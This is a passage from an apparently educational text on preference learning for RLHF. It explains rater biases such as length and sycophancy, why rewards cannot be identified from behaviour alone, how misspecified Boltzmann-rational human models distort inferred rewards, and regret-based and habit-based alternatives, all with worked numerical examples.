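A developer can measure how much of an effect is bias by using pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. Suppose the developer adds 100 words of padding to a response, and raters choose the padded version 73% of the time. Since the padding doesn't improve the response, the bias is ln(73/27), or about 1.0 per 100 words. Subtracting 1.0 from the fitted gap of 0.5 in our first example gives the true gap of −0.5.

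The developer can also add such pairs to the training data, but must label them as ties, because biased raters would keep preferring the padded version. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, fine-tuned preference models on artificial pairs that contrasted features such as length, jargon and sycophancy. This brought the models closer to human judgements, though a large mismatch remained. Agreement with the user is also harder to isolate than padding, because changing whether a response agrees usually changes what it claims.

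Giving raters more time or information can help even when the developer doesn't know which bias they have. If more time reduced the raters' bias from 0.01 to 0.002 per word, the longer response in our first example would seem worse to them by 0.3. Raters would then choose it 43% of the time, and about 180 comparisons would distinguish that from an even split at two standard errors. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. But extra time and information correct only the mistakes caused by lacking them. A specialist who has checked every fact may still prefer the answer that sounds more confident.

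## How a wrong model of the rater distorts the inferred reward

To correct a bias that all raters share, a developer needs information beyond the raters' choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this holds for any bias if we assume nothing about how people choose. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

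Suppose raters choose a over b 73% of the time. Each of these explanations fits:

| Reward gap r(a) − r(b) | How raters choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 |
| −1 | Boltzmann-rational with β = −1, so they usually pick the worse response |
| −0.5 | Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, but with a bias worth 1.5 towards the style of a |
| 0 | They pick a 73% of the time whatever it is worth |

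More observations would not help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the reward could still be anything. A robot can't hedge against this uncertainty either. For every policy it might follow, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

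When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the behaviour, so an explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.

Several useless explanations come close to that minimum, because each adds only a few lines to the program for the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so we can't use simplicity to tell a plausible reward function from its opposite.

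The explanation we would endorse is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, seeing an irrelevant number beforehand changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that this explanation is longer is a conjecture, based on the complexity of human biases, disagreements about what counts as rational, and the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation was the shortest program. The proof that every reward function fits the behaviour doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

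In poker, opposite rewards can lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. We could learn more by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly to get what she wants.

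Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative because observation can't establish them. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The Bradley–Terry model with a positive β is also a normative assumption. It rules out every row of the table except the first, and we can't tell from the raters' choices whether that is right.

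### Learning biases from known rewards

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) look for assumptions weak enough to allow for unknown biases. They give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month ahead and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed only random mistakes couldn't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. One who assumed that the student overvalued short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

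They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that we know the person's reward on some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Known rewards rule out many of the useless explanations. Suppose we tell raters to pick the shorter response and later tell them to pick the longer one. If they choose a 73% of the time under both instructions, they are ignoring the reward. If they follow the instructions, we can rule out that explanation.

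In the version with known rewards, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network, the planner, to predict a demonstrator's actions from a map and a reward function. They then kept the planner fixed and adjusted the reward on new maps until the predicted actions matched the observed ones. In the other version, they learned the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal. The simulated demonstrators had biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness and yielding to nearby temptations.

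Learning the planner sometimes led to better inference than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this hurt inference much more than learning the bias helped. That obstacle matters less for raters who compare two finished responses, since predicting their choices doesn't require planning a route. The assumption that biases carry over between tasks is harder to avoid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The same variation makes it hard to calibrate β for raters of text.

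### The cost of assuming Boltzmann rationality

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much biases harm reward inference when the robot knows about them and when it doesn't. They started with the standard formula for the value of a state, which is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action offers. They then changed one part of the formula at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational human. Some overestimated their control over chance events, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and others looked only a few steps ahead.

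Each simulated human acted in 20 small random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The robot used Bayes' rule to infer the reward, and the researchers scored it by the negative log of the probability it gave the true reward. When the robot had the correct human model and saw 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight irrational humans were more informative than the rational one, provided the researchers chose the right degree of irrationality. The exception was a human who perceived gains and losses on a distorted scale.

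A biased human's behaviour can reveal more about their reward than a rational human's, because a rational human often behaves the same way under many different rewards. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, the most far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever speed it preferred. The robot inferring the reward scored 1.38, where lower is better, which is about what it would have scored by guessing (ln 4 = 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the robot's score improved to 0.69.

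The researchers then had the robot assume that every human was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This wrong assumption harmed inference much more than the differences between the humans did. The robot sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In the random environments, a robot that ignored the behaviour would give each of the 64 rewards a probability of 1.6%, but a misled robot can give the true reward a much lower probability.

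In one example, a short-sighted walker is on a grid with a small reward nearby and another reward farther away. The walker plans at most four steps ahead and can't see the distant reward, so they walk to the near one. A robot that assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational infers that the distant reward can't be much larger than the near one.

Suppose the near reward is worth 1, and the robot considers values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely for the distant one. With β = 1, and ignoring the length of the walk, one trip to the near reward lowers the probability that the distant one is worth 4 from 20% to 2.8%. A second trip lowers it to 0.3%. A robot that knew how far the walker could see would leave it at 20%, because the walk is no evidence about the value of a reward the walker couldn't see.

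The same short-sightedness can also make the reward easier to infer. If the distant reward is worth 4, a rational walker heads for it whether the near one is worth 0 or 1, while a short-sighted walker stops at the near one only if it is worth 1.

The robot often did much better when it assumed the right kind of human bias, even to the wrong degree, than when it used the Boltzmann model. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was also better than assuming neither. All the humans in these experiments were simulated, so the results show how much a correct model would help, but they don't show which biases real people have.

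### How wrong the model can be

Two theoretical analyses seem to disagree about how much harm a wrong human model does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the Boltzmann model tolerates more misspecification than the assumption that people act optimally. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny error in the human model can produce an enormous error in the reward. They are measuring different errors:

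| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the human model | Any difference between actual and assumed behaviour | KL divergence of actual from assumed behaviour |
| Error in the reward | The learned reward has different optimal policies or, on a stricter standard, ranks policies differently | Squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters |
| Data | Unlimited | A finite set of demonstrations |

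Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1, and a developer who assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 2 because the raters have β = 2. By Skalse and Abate's standard this is not an error, since the better response still ranks first, but the squared distance between the true and inferred gaps is 1. If the true gap is instead 0.02 and the developer infers −0.02, the squared distance is only 0.0016, but the learned reward ranks the worse response first and so has the wrong optimal policy.

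With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward under which the assumed model would produce exactly the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate's main tool is the resulting condition that the inference is safe if people behave as the model would under some reward equivalent to the true one.

The driver's three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the best route as long as the driver takes it most often. If the driver takes the routes 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, the learner still ranks the first route highest, but it wrongly ranks the third above the second. On the stricter standard, the only harmless deviation from the assumed model is a different β, because any other deviation changes the relative sizes of the gaps between the inferred rewards.

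A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no such margin. In the earlier example, it treats every route the driver takes as one of the best, so even occasional trips on the worse routes mislead it.

The Boltzmann model can therefore still rank options correctly when people's mistakes follow an unexpected pattern, but not when people usually choose the worse option, as the short-sighted walker does and as raters do when they prefer a longer, worse response. A correct ranking is also not enough for RLHF, because training with a KL penalty depends on the sizes of the differences in reward.

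Hong and colleagues prove their negative result with an artificial example. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they prefer small or large numbers. The person is Boltzmann-rational except when θ is very close to 0, where they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around one number. If that number is 1 and the robot observes the person picking it, the robot infers that θ is close to 1. The KL divergence averages over all the numbers the person might pick, so narrowing the interval can make the model error arbitrarily small without changing the robot's inference.

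This construction needs a continuous range of options. It does not work when the rater chooses between two responses, because a small divergence on every pair means that all the choice probabilities are close to the model's predictions.

Their positive result requires the log-probability of each choice to curve downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

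(2/c) × KL divergence of actual from assumed behaviour.

With unlimited data, the learned reward minimises the loss, so the curvature makes the loss at the true reward higher by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. The loss at the true reward is exactly the KL divergence above the lowest loss any model could reach, so it exceeds the loss at the learned reward by at most that much. This proves the bound, since the squared distance can then be at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

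For the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the curvature at a gap of d is σ(d)σ(−d), which shrinks quickly as the gap grows. The multiplier 2/c is 8 if all gaps are close to 0, 44 if they can be as large as 3, and about 2,000 if they can be as large as 6.9.

Suppose two responses are equally good, but raters choose one of them 58.4% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.014, and the learned reward gap is 0.34 instead of 0. Now suppose the true gap is 6.9, so the model predicts that raters will choose the better response 99.9% of the time, but they choose it only 99% of the time. The divergence is again 0.014, but the learned gap is 4.6, an error of 2.3. The guarantee is therefore weak for very lopsided pairs.

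Some natural behaviour also violates the curvature condition. In one small maze, moving up is the best action when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. Seeing someone move up therefore supports two separate ranges of reward, and a small change in the model of the human could shift the best estimate from one range to the other.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In the mazes, some demonstrators underestimated chance events or discounted the future too heavily, and the error in the inferred reward grew with their bias, without sudden jumps. For Lunar Lander, the researchers collected games from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot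 that modelled them as skilled pilots could wrongly infer that they were aiming at a nearer pad. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model of the player moved from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation network.

This optimism is compatible with the large losses Chan and colleagues found. Under Hong's bound, reward errors are small when the human model is nearly right, but the Boltzmann model was far from right for most of Chan's simulated humans. The Lunar Lander experiment is also an easy test, because the robot had to infer only one number and the "true" human was itself a network.

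### Raters who judge decisions

The human model can also be wrong about what people evaluate. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to video clips, they assumed that raters compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

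V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the total reward that someone could still collect from a state by acting optimally. Regret is zero if every action was optimal. The rater chooses clip 1 with probability σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1), so the logistic curve stays and only the quantity inside it changes.

Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1, a crash has a reward of −50 and nothing else affects the reward. The first clip includes neither, so a rater who added up rewards would prefer it 73% of the time. But its regret is 50, because the car was safe at the start and could no longer avoid a crash by the end. The second clip has a regret of 0, because a scrape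 was the best outcome still available. A rater who judged by regret would almost always choose the second clip.

Preferences based on regret can also identify rewards that preferences based on summed reward cannot. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit for every step until it reaches a goal, and raters compare clips of equal length that end before the goal. Every clip has the same total, so raters who add up rewards choose at random. Their choices fit a reward of +1 per step equally well, and an agent trained on that reward would avoid the goal forever. Raters who follow the regret model prefer steps towards the goal to steps away from it, which rules out a positive reward per step. Knox and colleagues prove this more generally. With unlimited comparisons generated by regret, the regret model recovers a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while the summed-reward model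 can fail to do so even when raters follow it.

The researchers also trained people on a gridworld task and collected their comparisons. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and learning from the choices with the regret model led to policies that earned more of the task's true reward. Moves in the task had no random outcomes, so the data don't show how people judge a bad decision that turns out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible for a task they don't understand.

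If two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the two models give the same probabilities. Most single-turn chatbot data meets these conditions, since both responses answer the same prompt and are complete. The difference matters when raters judge part of a longer task, such as an excerpt from an AI agent's work. For example, an agent that has found the cause of a bug but hasn't yet fixed it has made good decisions but earned little reward.

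### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann model treats a person's mistakes as independent, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has taken the same slow route to work four days in a row. If we know what this person wants from a route, the Boltzmann model still predicts the faster route on the fifth day, because the earlier trips don't affect its prediction.

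Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy, with probability proportional to

exp(β × the policy's expected return).

The policy determines what the person does in every state, so each observed action is evidence about what they will do later. After the person takes the slow route four times, the model assigns most of its probability to policies that take that route.

This also changes how much we should infer about a reward from repeated choices. In the earlier example, the driver cared either about speed, with the three routes worth 2, 1 and 0, or about scenery, with the values reversed, and we considered both equally likely. Suppose the driver takes the third route four times. If each trip is a separate choice with β = 1, the odds in favour of scenery are exp(8), or about 3,000 to 1. If the driver made one Boltzmann-rational choice and then kept to it out of habit,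 the odds are only exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, and treating the trips as separate choices overstates the evidence. Training a reward model overstates it in the same way if 100 choices by a rater who always picks the response with bullet points are counted as 100 independent judgements.

Calculating probabilities over all possible policies is difficult, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated them with a neural network that receives a set of random numbers along with the current state. Each set of numbers produces a different policy, and the model updates a probability distribution over the numbers as a person acts. They tested the model on *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players prepare soup together. The model predicted real players' actions much better than the Boltzmann model and about as well as a network trained on many recorded games.

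These tests show that the model predicts behaviour well when the reward is known. Laidlaw and Dragan hope it will also improve reward inference, but the *Overcooked* experiments did not test that. A wider range of possible habits could even make inference harder, because a habit can explain behaviour that would otherwise be evidence about the reward.

### A judge with a known rule

All the experiments so far in this section used small decision problems, such as mazes, simulated vehicles and a cooking game. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as a world model rather than a reward model. From a description of a robot about to push a cube, it had to give the probability of each of 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching its target or falling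 off the table.

The push took place in a simulator, where the outcome depended on friction, delay and small errors in position that were hidden from the model. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these factors for each push, so they knew how often each outcome occurred. They first trained the model on these frequencies until it was accurate. On new layouts, its estimate of the probability of an accident was off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

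They then continued training with comparisons. A simulated judge saw the outcome of one run and picked which of two described outcomes was closer to it. The Bradley–Terry loss used the model's probabilities as the outcomes' strengths, so the predicted chance that outcome i would beat outcome j was p(i)/[p(i) + p(j)]. This is the Direct Preference Optimization loss with λ = 1 and a starting model that gives every outcome the same probability.

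The judge always told the truth, but an outcome can be close to what happened without ever happening itself. Suppose a cube ends on the target 80% of the time and falls off the table 20% of the time, and never stops elsewhere on the table. Suppose also that "elsewhere on the table" is one step from each of the other outcomes, which are two steps apart. It then beats "off the table" whenever the cube reaches the target, and beats "on target" whenever the cube falls. If the judge compares all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit is:

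| Outcome | True frequency | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| On target | 80% | 66% |
| Elsewhere on the table | 0% | 25% |
| Off the table | 20% | 9% |

Collecting more comparisons would not correct these figures, but a likelihood based on the judge's actual rule recovers the truth. Under that rule, a cube that stopped elsewhere on the table would produce a tie between the other two outcomes. The judge never reports such a tie, so the likelihood assigns zero probability to the cube stopping elsewhere.

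Shi and colleagues observed the same failure in the trained model. The table shows results after 64 comparisons for each push. It gives two figures where the researchers repeated the training on a second set of comparisons. "Absent outcomes" are those that none of the 80 runs produced. The last column shows how often the model wrongly rejected a push when it applied the accident threshold chosen before the comparisons.

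| Training | Probability on absent outcomes | Pushes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before comparisons | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 39.0%, 43.1% | 12.8%, 13.2% |
| Likelihood that knows the judge's rule | 0.5%, 0.6% | 1.7%, 1.5% |

The Bradley–Terry loss placed 33% to 43% of the probability on absent outcomes across all amounts of data, with the lowest share coming from the fewest comparisons. The researchers had calculated before training that the best Bradley–Terry fit would place 37.9% there. Both methods learned from the same comparisons, so the shift came from the loss rather than the data.

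The trained model still usually gave the highest probability to the most common outcome. As in the Borda result for pooled raters, an outcome's score reflects how often it wins comparisons. This would be less of a problem for a reward model, because nobody reads its scores as frequencies. Choosing a new accident threshold removed most of the loss in decision quality, but it required the true frequencies that the comparisons were meant to replace.

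Some of the misplaced probability was on physically impossible combinations, such as a cube that had dropped off the table but ended up on it. After the researchers removed these, the Bradley–Terry loss still placed about 29 percentage points more probability on absent outcomes than the other method did. Some absent outcomes might be merely rare, but the figure was still 34% to 37% with 252 runs per push instead of 80.

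The experiment covers one simulated task, one small language model and one artificial judge. The successful likelihood depended on knowing exactly how that judge decided, and the researchers didn't test whether an estimated rule would work. Nobody knows the exact rule people follow when they compare chatbot responses. The studies of length and sycophancy do show that a wrong human model affects what reward models learn from people's choices. But none of the alternatives in this section, from learned planners to regret and habitual policies, has yet been tested by training a language reward model on real raters' comparisons.
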